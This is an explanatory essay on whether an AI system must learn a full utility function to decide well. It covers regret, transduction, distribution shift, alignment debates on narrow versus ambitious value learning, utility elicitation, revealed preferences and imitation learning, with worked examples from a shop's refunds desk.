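# Must an AI learn the full utility function to act well on a distribution?

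## What is the difference between learning decisions and learning a utility function?

Developers can train an AI system to make good decisions in two ways. They can collect examples of good decisions and train the system to produce similar ones, or they can use the examples to estimate a function that scores every outcome and have the system look for decisions whose outcomes score highest. Economists and decision theorists call such a function a *utility function*. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, the usual name is *reward function*. The function carries more information than the decisions, because anyone who has it and knows enough about consequences can work out the decisions, but many different functions lead to the same decisions. Does a system that acts well over some range of cases then need the whole function, part of it,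 or none?

### Situations, policies and regret

A *situation* is what the system faces when it must act, such as a chess position, a customer's complaint, or a question typed into a chatbot. An *action* is something it can do in that situation. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are answers. A *distribution* over situations specifies how often each one comes up.

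Decision theorists usually attach utility to outcomes and treat uncertainty about the world separately. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, illustrate this with the refunds desk of an online shop. A customer reports a defective product, and the clerk can refund the money at once, refuse, or ask for the product back and inspect it. The clerk doesn't know the state of the world, which here means whether the product is really broken and whether the customer is telling the truth. Each act x leads to an outcome x(s) in each state s, and the value of the act is its average utility over the states:

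ν(x) = Σ p(s) · u(x(s))

Here p(s) is the probability that the clerk gives to state s, and u is the utility of the outcome.

Suppose the product costs 20 euros and return shipping costs 2. The shop loses 20 euros if it refunds a liar, 30 in future business if it refuses an honest customer, and nothing if it decides correctly. If q is the chance that the customer is honest, the expected utility is −20(1 − q) for refunding at once, −30q for refusing, and −2 for asking for the product back, whether or not the customer is honest. Refunding is best when q is above 0.9, refusing is best when q is below about 0.07, and asking for the product back is best in between. A clerk who has learned only the decisions knows those two thresholds, or just has a feel for which customers fall in each range. Knowing the utilities would let the clerk calculate the thresholds, and recalculate them when the courier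 raises its prices.

*Regret* measures how much utility a policy loses compared with the best one. For a policy π and situations x drawn from a distribution D, the expected regret is

Regret(π) = E [ max over a of u(x, a) − u(x, π(x)) ]

where E is the average over D (and over the policy's own random choices, if it makes any) and u(x, a) is the expected utility of action a in situation x. Suppose half of the shop's customers have q = 0.95 and half have q = 0.5. A policy of refunding everybody is right about the trustworthy half. On each doubtful customer it loses 10 euros on average where inspection would have lost 2, so its regret over all customers is 4 euros a case. On a distribution with only trustworthy customers, the same policy has no regret at all. Whether a policy is good is always a question about some distribution.

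### What the labels contain

Most training data for decisions are demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration records a situation and the action an expert took in it. A comparison records a situation, two possible actions, and a person's judgment of which is better. Neither records utilities, so inferring a utility function from them requires assumptions about how people choose.

According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the most common assumption in machine learning about how people choose is *Boltzmann rationality*. Under this assumption, the probability that a person picks option c is proportional to exp(β · E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility and β is a constant. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. If someone picks one answer over another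 nine times in ten, we can then infer roughly how much more they value it, as well as which one they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are often systematic, as in loss aversion, rather than random. Benavoli and colleagues object that annotators usually have to pick a winner even when they find two answers incomparable, so they may pick the other one next time, and a system that learns from them will treat this inconsistency as irrationality.

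*Direct learning* fits a policy straight to the labels. *Two-stage learning* first fits a *reward model*, a network that predicts the scores, and then trains or selects a policy that scores well on it. For language models, the best-known direct method is direct preference optimization (DPO), and the best-known two-stage method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Vapnik's advice

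The least ambitious thing a learner can aim for is a set of answers to the particular cases at hand. A policy is more ambitious because it must cover any case that might come up. A utility function is more ambitious still because, together with beliefs about consequences, it yields a policy for any set of options. Learning one of these also gives the learner the less ambitious ones, at least in principle, but doesn't give it the more ambitious ones.

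Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, is the best-known advocate of learning no more than a task requires. In his chapter of Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien's *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), he warns against solving a more general problem as an intermediate step towards the one you care about. He advises against estimating a probability density when you need only a function, or estimating a function when you need only its values at a few given points. The last item on his list is the most relevant here: "Do not estimate predictive values if your goal is to act well."

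In his lecture slides *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, Vapnik distinguishes *identifying* an unknown function from *imitating* it. Identification, the goal of classical statistics, requires an estimate f close to the true function f₀, with ‖f − f₀‖ ≤ ε for some small ε. Vapnik asks only for imitation, which requires R(f) − R(f₀) ≤ ε, where R is the expected loss on new cases. Imitation is the weaker requirement because two functions can be far apart and still perform about equally well on the cases that come up. With many variables and limited data, it may be the only one that can be met. The difference R(f) − R(f₀) is the counterpart of regret.

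The most literal application of the advice is *transduction*. A transductive learner receives labelled examples together with the unlabelled cases that need answers, and it returns labels for those cases without producing a general rule. This might help because there are only finitely many ways to label a finite set of points, so all functions that agree on those points count as one, and because the unlabelled cases carry information about how the data cluster. On a drug-discovery data set with 1,909 labelled molecules and 634 test molecules, Vapnik reports a score of 74.5% for an inductive method (one that learns a general rule) and 82.3% for its transductive version. This isn't a clean test of the principle, because only 2.2% of the training molecules were active, against nearly 24% of the test molecules, and the transductive method may have gained partly by detecting that difference. Chapelle,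 Vapnik and Weston found smaller improvements in *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions*, which compared a transductive classifier with a standard inductive one, the support vector machine, on seven data sets. The transductive classifier tied on one and won on the other six by between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about whether transduction is the easier problem. *Semi-Supervised Learning* ends with an imaginary debate in which one researcher points out that you could get a function by running a transductive method on every possible input, one at a time. The defender of transduction answers that this fails when there are several test points, because the answers then depend on which points came together. But the defender concedes that a method with an implicit decision function is inductive, even if nobody writes the function down.

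By that standard, a trained policy is not transductive. A language model is a general rule because it gives an answer to any prompt, including prompts nobody had thought of when it was trained. People sometimes use "transduction" more loosely, to mean learning decisions without modelling what makes them good. This looser sense is the relevant one for policies and utility functions, and it rests on the last item of Vapnik's list, not on his theorems about given test points.

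### Four kinds of distribution shift

In Vapnik's set-up, training and test cases come from the same distribution. He mentions an early study in which he and a colleague used data from one medical clinic to classify the patients of another. Transduction helped a good deal, but he adds that this kind of adaptation is hard to formalise. The algorithm also had the new clinic's patient data before it classified anyone, whereas a policy already in use doesn't have its new cases in advance.

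*Distribution shift* is any difference between the cases in training and the cases in use. The term covers several things that are worth keeping apart, and the refunds desk has a version of each:

- New inputs. The shop starts to sell furniture, and complaints come in that resemble nothing in the records.
- New wordings or options. The same complaint arrives in another language, or the clerk gains a fourth choice, such as store credit. A policy over three actions has no entry for store credit. A utility function over outcomes applies to it as soon as somebody works out what store credit leads to.
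- Changed dynamics, where *dynamics* means the way actions lead to outcomes. If return shipping goes from 2 euros to 5, the threshold for an immediate refund drops from 0.9 to 0.75. The shop's goals are the same as before, but some of its old decisions are now wrong.
- Shift that the policy itself causes. The shop refunds freely, word gets around, and more liars call. Something similar happens to a self-driving car that drifts a little from the line its human demonstrator took, and soon meets stretches of road that no demonstration covers.

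Whether a learned utility function holds up better than a policy when circumstances change depends on what the function scores. Benavoli and colleagues learn the value of acts directly from people's choices, without separating beliefs from tastes, and they describe this as the common setting in machine learning. If such a model scores the act "ask for the product back", its score depends on the old shipping price, so a price change makes both the model and the policy wrong. Even a learned function that scores outcomes is only an estimate. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah lists distribution shift that makes the learned utility function invalid among the practical problems he can ignore only because he assumes unlimited data and computing power.

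### The dispute in alignment research

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have debated a similar choice about learning human values. Paul Christiano described the two ends of the range in an Arbital essay, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. At the ambitious end, an AI learns a person's preferences over long-term outcomes so thoroughly that it could keep pursuing them after the person's death. At the narrow end, it learns, for example, that the user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and doesn't look for radically different plans that might serve the user's deeper values better.

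*Assistance games* are a way of learning a utility function. The robot's only objective is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Much of the appeal of this approach is that uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let the human overrule it. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the human is only boundedly rational, the robot stays under human supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the human's utility function. A policy trained directly on decisions need not contain any estimate of that uncertainty.

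Ambitious learning is very hard, however. The AI must answer questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and extrapolate to technologies that don't exist yet. To do better than the people it learns from, it must also know where they go wrong, which Christiano thinks is very hard to infer even from infinite data. A user can check a prediction of what they will approve next, but nobody knows the full correct description of a person's values, so a model of them can't be checked the same way.

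Christiano admits that people will eventually want AI systems to make much better plans than their own, which is a problem for the narrow approach. But he thinks the approach can achieve more than it seems to. People's short-term goals include staying in control of their AI systems and understanding their own values better, and an AI could pursue those goals with all its ingenuity. It could also help people deliberate with fewer mistakes. Christiano groups three designs under the name *act-based agents*. An approval-directed agent picks whichever action its user would rate highest, an imitation learner does what the user would tell it to do, and a narrow value learner acts as the user would prefer.

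Christiano's main argument for act-based agents, in *Act based agents*, is that they tolerate error. Even a crude model of a person is enough to predict that the person wouldn't approve of being killed, and a roughly correct one leads the system to ask questions and avoid manipulation, so its mistakes get corrected. The drawback is that such a system has only as much foresight as its user. Christiano also grants that "narrow" preferences have no sharp boundary. A chess player has preferences about castling now, keeping the bishop, winning the game and living a fulfilling life, and it isn't clear where in that range the dangers start.

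Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, proposed a variant that he first called *policy approval* and later policy alignment. An ordinary value learner maximises the human's expected utility under the AI's own beliefs, whereas Demski's agent uses the human's beliefs, which amounts to doing what the human would want it to do. If the AI is confident that a plan will turn out well, the humans are confident that it will turn out badly, and there is no time to find out, the value learner goes ahead and Demski's agent doesn't. Policy approval still involves a utility function, but the AI never has to separate it from the human's beliefs. That separation is hard to infer from behaviour alone, because a clerk who ignores the risk of fraud may think fraud is rare or may not mind it much. One objection is that human beliefs are often poor. An AI that knows the winning lottery numbers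 should surely buy the ticket, even for a user who thinks lotteries are a waste of money. Demski replies that a user who trusts the AI's judgement about lotteries would approve of the purchase, and that a user with good reason to distrust it would be right not to.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption, shared by DPO and RLHF, that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. They argue that people build their preferences from reasons and values as they go, that some of those values can't be traded off on one scale, and that an AI system should follow the norms of its role, such as those of a good assistant. They accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks, where people are willing to put their values on a single scale.

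In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, disagreed about how much an AI could learn. Christiano imagined a user who asks an AI to paint all the cars pink. The AI treats the request as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve, and it learns from rejected plans that big side effects are bad. He thought how hard this would be to learn was an empirical question. Yudkowsky doubted that experiments would settle it in time. In his view, a toy system might appear to have learned a concept perfectly only because its test problems were the same as its training problems, leaving the crucial part of the assumption untested.

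## How much of the utility function do good decisions on one distribution need?

No policy can do better than the best action in any situation, so a policy has zero regret exactly when it always takes a best action, except possibly in situations with zero probability. Such a policy need not contain any information about how much better the best action is than the others, or about the utility of anything in situations that never arise.

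In the refunds desk example, refusing an honest customer costs the shop 30 euros. If the true cost were 300, the clerk should refuse only customers whose chance of being honest is below 0.7%, instead of below 7%. This tenfold difference in one of the utilities changes the right decision only for customers between those two thresholds. If the shop has no such customers, the clerk can make the right decisions without ever finding out which figure is correct.

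### An accurate estimate is enough, but not necessary

Estimating the utility function is still one way to reach good decisions, and a simple bound shows why it works. Fix a situation, and let û be an estimate of the true utility u. Let a* be the action that is really best and â the action with the highest estimated utility, which is the one the agent takes. The regret in that situation splits into three parts:

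u(a*) − u(â) = [u(a*) − û(a*)] + [û(a*) − û(â)] + [û(â) − u(â)]

The middle part can't be positive, because no action has a higher estimate than â. Dropping it leaves

u(a*) − u(â) ≤ |u(a*) − û(a*)| + |û(â) − u(â)|

The regret is at most the estimation error at the best action plus the error at the chosen action. If the estimate is never off by more than ε, the agent loses at most 2ε. If ε is less than half the gap between the best action and the second-best, the agent loses nothing, because errors that small can't make another action look better than the best one.

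But low regret doesn't imply an accurate estimate. In a small example that shows this, an agent chooses between actions A and B in two cases, and case 1 comes up 70% of the time.

| Case and action | True utility | Crude estimate | Close estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 (probability 0.7), A | 10 | 1 | 7.9 |
| Case 1 (probability 0.7), B | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Case 2 (probability 0.3), A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
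| Case 2 (probability 0.3), B | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The crude estimate is wrong everywhere, by as much as 9. But it correctly ranks A highest in case 1 and B highest in case 2, so an agent that follows it has no regret. The bound allows an average regret of up to 15.

The close estimate is exactly right in case 2 and off by about 2 in case 1. In case 1 it is too low for A and too high for B, and the two errors together just exceed the gap of 4 between A and B. The agent therefore picks B in case 1 and loses 4 each time, for an average loss of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. This is about a third of the 8.5 that the best policy earns. Choosing between the two estimates by numerical accuracy would therefore select the one that leads to worse decisions.

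The options in case 1 could instead be B for certain or a gamble with an even chance of A or nothing, where "nothing" has a utility of 0 under the true function and both estimates. Under the true function, B is worth 6 and the gamble is worth 5. Under the crude estimate, B is worth 0 and the gamble is worth 0.5, so the agent wrongly gambles. Under the close estimate, B is worth 8 and the gamble is worth 3.95, so the agent correctly takes B. The crude estimate ranked A and B correctly but gave B the same utility as nothing, an error that didn't affect the original choice but does affect this one. Many other functions also fit the correct choices in the original two cases, and they too differ on whether the gamble is better than B.

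### Which parts of the function matter

For linear programs, researchers can say exactly which facts about the objective a good decision depends on. In a *linear program*, the decision-maker picks a vector x from a known set of feasible options to minimise a total cost c·x, where c lists the cost of each component. Suppose the decision-maker knows only that c belongs to some set C, but can measure a few combinations of c's entries. In *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?*, Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2025) identify the directions of c that matter for the best choice, and find that a small, well-chosen set of measurements is often enough to determine that choice.

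According to *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (2026), the measurements suffice if and only if any two cost vectors in C that give the same measurements also have the same optimal decisions. The decision-maker can then take any cost vector in C that fits the measurements and optimise as if it were the true one.

If every possible route for a delivery van crosses the same toll bridge, the toll adds to the cost of the trip but can't affect the choice of route, so the planner can treat it as zero. If there are just two routes, and each has one stretch of road that the other lacks, the planner only needs to know which stretch costs more. But if a ferry opens and some routes avoid the bridge, the toll, which the planner never had to learn, can affect which route is best.

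The decision-relevant directions are often far fewer than the entries of c, according to *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (2026). Finding the smallest set of measurements that works for every c in C appears to be computationally hard, so the paper also considers a weaker requirement, that the measurements settle the decision for the c the decision-maker faces. For example, if the planner knows that one stretch costs at least 5 euros and learns that the other costs 3, the planner doesn't need to measure the first more precisely, but might have needed to if the other had cost more.

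### Asking questions until the decision is settled

Decision analysts came to the same issue because people get tired of answering questions about their utilities. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) shows how to make decisions knowing only a small part of the utility function, although it starts from the textbook position that "Rational decision making requires full knowledge of the utility function".

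The application is prenatal diagnosis. A pregnant woman decides whether to have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, both of which carry a risk of miscarriage, and later whether to continue the pregnancy. The model has 108 possible outcomes. Clinicians had often dealt with this complexity by using one utility function for everybody, which led them to advise all women over 35 to have a test. But the best choice depended heavily on the woman's own attitudes to miscarriage and to having a child with Down's syndrome.

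The usual way to measure a person's utilities is the *standard gamble*. The analyst assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, the analyst asks whether the person would rather have it for certain or take a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The outcome's utility is the value of p at which the person has no preference. In the earlier example, B would have a utility of 0.6 on a scale from nothing to A. Finding that value takes a series of questions, and a complete utility function requires a series for every outcome.

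Chajewska and colleagues start instead from a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from earlier patients. At each step, their algorithm finds the strategy with the highest expected utility, averaging over everything still uncertain about the current patient. It then estimates how much utility she should expect to lose by following that strategy instead of the best one under her true utilities. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the algorithm stops and recommends the strategy. Otherwise it selects the standard-gamble question whose answer should improve the decision most, and updates the distribution with her answer. The next question may well concern a different outcome.

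In tests on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women, the algorithm asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. With a stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9. The average loss was at most 0.04 with the looser threshold and 0.015 with the stricter one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions were also easier than usual. People answer most reliably when they are far from indifferent, and the algorithm's first question was on average 0.41 away from the point of indifference.

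These results depend on a good starting distribution and on knowing the probabilities of the medical outcomes. A woman with unusual values may get a recommendation that suits the typical patient better than it suits her, because the stopping rule limits only the expected loss. The largest loss in the tests was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one. Chajewska and colleagues had too little data to model how a person's utilities for different outcomes depend on each other, so they treated those utilities as independent.

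Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, do without a starting distribution. They assume only that the user's utility function lies in some set U, which might consist of an upper and a lower bound on each utility. The worst-case regret of a decision x is then

MR(x) = max over u in U, and over feasible x′, of [u(x′) − u(x)]

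and the system recommends the decision for which this is smallest. (Here the worst case is over utility functions that the user might have, whereas the regret defined earlier is an average over situations.) Suppose that in case 1 of the example we know only that A is worth between 7 and 12, and B between 3 and 8. Choosing A could cost at most 1, if A is worth 7 and B is worth 8. Choosing B could cost 9. The system recommends A, and it can ask whether B is worth more than 7. If the user says no, the worst-case regret of A drops to zero and there is nothing left to ask, even though A could still be worth anything from 7 to 12.

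Boutilier and colleagues compared several ways of choosing questions. *Halve largest gap* always asks about the most uncertain utility, so that knowledge of the whole function improves evenly, and it has the best theoretical guarantees. *Current solution* asks only about the parts of the function that affect the decision at hand, and it worked much better in practice. This is fairly direct evidence that learning the utility function evenly is an inefficient way to reach a good decision. Wang and Boutilier likewise choose standard-gamble questions to reduce worst-case regret quickly.

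The method assumes nothing about what people's utilities are typically like, but it requires the user's answers to be correct. One wrong answer can exclude the true utility function from U, and then the worst-case guarantee no longer covers it. The system must also know which options are feasible. Large problems are much easier if the utility is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few attributes, because otherwise the number of separate utilities grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

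Sometimes it makes sense to stop learning about utilities before the best decision is certain. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that even relevant information about utilities may improve the decision only slightly, and that the system can safely ignore such information if the improvement doesn't justify the burden of obtaining it.

### Predicting what people will buy

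Unlike an elicitation system, which chooses its questions, a shop has to learn from whatever its customers buy at whatever prices apply. Economists call such data *revealed preferences*. In the standard model, a buyer with a fixed budget picks the bundle of goods she values most among those she can afford. Her *demand function* gives the bundle she buys at each combination of prices and budget, so it is a policy.

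For a long time, economists mainly asked whether any utility function could explain a given set of purchases. Afriat's theorem, from the 1960s, shows that if any increasing utility function explains a finite set of purchases, then so does a simple one that is concave (each extra unit adds no more than the one before) and made of flat pieces. But a function that fits past purchases can be useless for predicting new ones. In 2006, Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra asked instead how many purchases one must see to predict future ones at prices from the same distribution.

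*Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) first shows that if we assume only that the buyer's utility is increasing and concave, no finite number of purchases guarantees useful predictions for every distribution of prices. We therefore need further assumptions about the buyer even if we only want to predict purchases, not learn the utility function.

Beigman and Vohra's positive result adds one assumption, that the buyer's purchases don't change too abruptly with her income. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, state it as follows. Suppose that a known constant L limits how fast demand x(p) can change with income. Then for any distribution of prices p, an algorithm can find a demand function x̂ with

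E |x̂(p) − x(p)|² ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of purchases it needs grows only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. The average E is over the same distribution of prices that produced the data. At prices which that distribution rarely produces, x̂ can be badly wrong.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth make stronger assumptions and get a practical algorithm that also makes it easy to see what is left unlearned. In their main case the utility is linear, so each unit of good i adds a fixed value vᵢ. The buyer takes all there is of the good with the most value for its price, then moves on to the next best until the money runs out. So if she buys more of good i than of good j, vᵢ/vⱼ must be at least the price ratio pᵢ/pⱼ. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value ratio of every pair of goods and tightens them with each purchase. To predict a new purchase, it uses any set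 of values that satisfies all the bounds.

Suppose a customer values a kilo of coffee three times as much as a kilo of tea, and coffee always costs either twice or five times as much as tea. She buys coffee first at the lower price and tea first at the higher one. From these purchases, the algorithm can learn only that the ratio of the two values is between 2 and 5. An estimate of 4.5 would be 50% too high but would still predict every purchase correctly at these prices. If coffee then cost four times as much as tea, the same estimate would wrongly predict that she buys coffee first.

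The proof works the same way. After enough purchases, prices rarely fall in the range where a ratio is still uncertain, so the uncertainty rarely affects a prediction. With d goods, about d² ln(d²/δ)/δ purchases are enough to predict the right bundle in at least 1 − δ of new cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires prices and budgets to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Zadimoghaddam and Roth extend the method to buyers who get less from each additional unit of a good, provided the utilities of different goods add up and their curvature is bounded. The predicted bundles are then only approximately right.

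Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced the number of purchases needed for linear utilities to about d/ε, where ε is the share of wrong predictions, and proved that no method can do much better. They also found that, for linear utilities, observing the buyer's utilities for bundles directly, instead of only what she buys, doesn't change the order of magnitude.

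For buyers who want goods in fixed proportions, purchases are better data than utility values. Someone who buys ingredients for a single recipe reveals all the proportions in one shopping trip, whereas the bound for learning from utility values still grows with the number of ingredients. One trip is enough only because the learner already knows that the buyer is following a recipe. When the buyer doesn't quite fit the assumed type, Balcan and colleagues can still guarantee predictions almost as good as those of the best function of that type.

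They also show that a learner that can set the prices can recover the utility function exactly. For linear utilities, the number of price settings it needs grows with the number of goods times the number of digits in the values. In the coffee example, the learner would try price ratios between 2 and 5 until it found the exact value, 3.

### Matching an expert without knowing the reward

Purchases in this model are separate decisions, but each decision a driver makes affects the situation the driver faces next. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a system can learn to perform as well as an expert in such a task without identifying the expert's reward function.

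They assume that the reward in a state s is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). In driving, the features φ(s) might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The weights w are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards over time, with rewards t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Because the reward is linear in the features, this value equals w·μ(π), where

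μ(π) = E [ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

The vector μ(π), called the policy's *feature expectations*, records how much of each feature the policy accumulates. If a learned policy π has feature expectations within ε of those of the expert's policy π_E, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ε

This holds for every permitted w, so it holds for the expert's. But because the learner doesn't know w, it has to match the expert on every feature. If the expert cares only about collisions and stays in the right lane out of habit, the learner must copy the habit too.

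The algorithm guesses at rewards to find such a policy. It starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and looks for new weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far. It stops when the widest margin is at most ε. A mixture of the policies, which picks one at random at the start of each run, then comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is modest, and that (2k/(ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm uses the weights only to find the next policy, so they need not approach the expert's.

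Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, only a few of which had rewards. The method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions. It needed even fewer when they specified in advance which regions had rewards, but not how large the rewards were.

They also built a highway simulator, in which one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm reproduced all five. One style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars, hitting any in the way. The learned policy always stayed in the middle lane, as the demonstrator had, and its collision score was 0.054, compared with the demonstrator's 0.060. The weights behind that policy included a small positive reward for collisions, although the demonstrator was supposed to be indifferent to them.

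The guarantee depends on having the right features. If the true reward isn't quite a weighted sum of them, the loss grows in proportion to the largest error this causes in any state. The learner also needs a model of how actions lead to new states, or a simulator, to work out a good policy for any weights it tries. Because it matches the expert's standard, it can inherit the expert's mistakes. The feature expectations are also specific to the conditions in which the expert drove. In heavier traffic, the same expert would spend more time outside the right lane and have more near misses, so the old totals would be the wrong target for the learner.

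## Is it worth estimating a reward function from demonstrations?

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses guessed reward functions only to match the expert, and they are not needed afterwards. A developer with the same demonstrations could also skip rewards, or try to infer the expert's actual reward function and keep it for later.

*Behavioural cloning* learns a policy without estimating a reward function. It treats each step of a demonstration as a labelled example and trains a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state. The trained classifier is the policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour, and a planner then computes the best policy for that reward. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and adjusting the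 policy. Like Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, they usually also need a model of the dynamics or a simulator.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued for inferring rewards in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A taxi driver's policy, for example, has to cover every junction in every kind of traffic, but her reward function might have only a few terms, for journey time, comfort and collisions. If the council closes a road, those terms stay the same and a planner can use them to find another route, although an AI learning from her driving would have only an estimate of them.

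### What a cloning error can cost

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked whether estimating the reward is worth the trouble. They began with a guarantee for cloning. Suppose the clone disagrees with the expert with probability ε, in states drawn from a distribution ν. If v_E and v_C are the values of the expert's policy and the clone's, with rewards t steps ahead again multiplied by γᵗ, then

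E [v_E − v_C] ≤ 2C‖R‖ε / (1 − γ)²

Here E is the average over starting states drawn from ν, and ‖R‖ is the size of the largest reward. The constant C depends on how well ν covers the states the expert goes on to visit, and equals 1 if ν is the expert's long-run distribution. The inequality holds for every reward function, so training the clone doesn't require knowing which one the expert has.

To prove the bound, we follow the expert through the task and, at each step, compare taking the expert's action with taking the clone's, with the clone making all later decisions in both cases. The two options differ only where the clone disagrees with the expert, which happens with probability ε (or at most Cε on average, if the states come from elsewhere). Where they differ, the gap in expected return is at most 2‖R‖/(1 − γ), because the discounted sum of future rewards lies within ±‖R‖/(1 − γ). Adding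 up the steps, with weight γᵗ for step t, gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

In their experiments, Piot and colleagues set γ to 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can then be worth more than 100. With C = 1, a clone that errs once in a thousand decisions can lose up to 2 × 0.001/0.0001 = 20. For a clone that errs once in a hundred, the bound is 200, which is more than there is to lose, so it guarantees nothing. (The 2 allows for negative rewards. Without them it can go, but the second figure is then 100, which is still everything.)

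Piot and colleagues compared this with the only similar guarantee they knew of for inverse reinforcement learning. It concerns an algorithm called SCIRL, which estimates how much of each feature the expert will go on to accumulate after each action. SCIRL then trains a classifier that scores actions by a weighted sum of these totals, and the weights define a reward function R̂. Its guarantee is

E [v* − v_E] ≤ C′/(1 − γ) · ( 2‖R̂‖ε/(1 − γ) + ε_Q )

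where v* is the value of the best policy, and both values are calculated with the learned reward R̂. If C′ were 1 and ε_Q were 0, the right-hand side would have the same form as the cloning bound. But ε_Q measures the error in the estimated feature totals, and C′ can exceed 1 even when the data come from the expert's own distribution. Piot and colleagues concluded that, as far as the theory goes, estimating a reward "only adds errors".

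I wouldn't lean on this comparison much.

The SCIRL bound limits how far the expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward, and a reward of zero everywhere would make that shortfall zero. It doesn't limit how far the learner falls short under the true reward. Both bounds are also worst-case, so a higher bound doesn't necessarily mean a higher loss in practice.

### Experiments on random decision problems

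Piot and colleagues then ran experiments on 100 randomly generated decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions, in which every action leads to one of 2 to 5 possible next states. For each problem they drew a reward function, computed an optimal policy to act as the expert, and recorded a run of 50 to 500 steps. A classifier and two inverse reinforcement learning algorithms (SCIRL and a method based on relative entropy) learned from the recording. The score was the share of the expert's value that each of the three lost, averaged over 100 recordings per problem.

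They also tested what happens when the dynamics change. For each problem, they altered the probabilities of the possible next states 50 times and kept the rewards the same. The benchmark was the expert's old policy, which a perfect clone would have learned.

| Expert's reward | Same dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Dense: a random value for every state and action | Cloning does better as data increase | Cloning still does better, and the expert's old policy stays fairly close to optimal |
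| Sparse: zero for at least 98% of state–action pairs | Reward learning improves and cloning gets somewhat worse, especially with few data | With enough data, reward learning beats the expert's old policy |
| State-only: a random value for every state, whatever the action | Reward learning does better | Reward learning beats the expert's old policy, with fewer data |

With dense rewards, a wrong action loses little reward because the next state offers a similar range of rewards. A reward learner, however, must estimate between 250 and 1,000 unrelated numbers from a single recording. With state-only rewards, it must estimate at most 100 numbers, and an action matters only through the states it leads to, so one wrong action can keep a clone in low-reward states for a long time. Piot and colleagues offered this kind of explanation but had no theory to support it.

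The results for changed dynamics are the strongest evidence here for Ng and Russell's argument. No amount of data would have let the clone match the planner, since even the expert's exact policy did worse than a new plan made with an estimated reward. But the planner had the large advantage of an exact model of the dynamics, while the clone had only the recording. The experiments therefore show how useful a learned reward is when the agent also has a good model of the world.

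### Compounding error

The square in the cloning bound comes from *compounding error*, which Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* for tasks of fixed length. A cloned policy causes its own distribution shift, like the self-driving car that drifts from its demonstrator's line. One mistake can take the policy somewhere the expert never went, where it is more likely to make another.

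Suppose a task has T steps, and the clone errs with probability ε in states that the expert visits. In the worst case it never recovers, so an error at the first step spoils T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps can then reach about εT²/2, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples it. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, about 5 steps are spoiled on average, compared with 0.1 if each error spoiled only its own step.

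Ross and Bagnell addressed this problem by training over several episodes and moving gradually from the expert's policy to the learned one, which improved results in a racing game and in Mario Bros. In a later algorithm, DAgger, the learner acts and the expert says what they would have done in the states it reaches. Both methods need an expert to be available during training.

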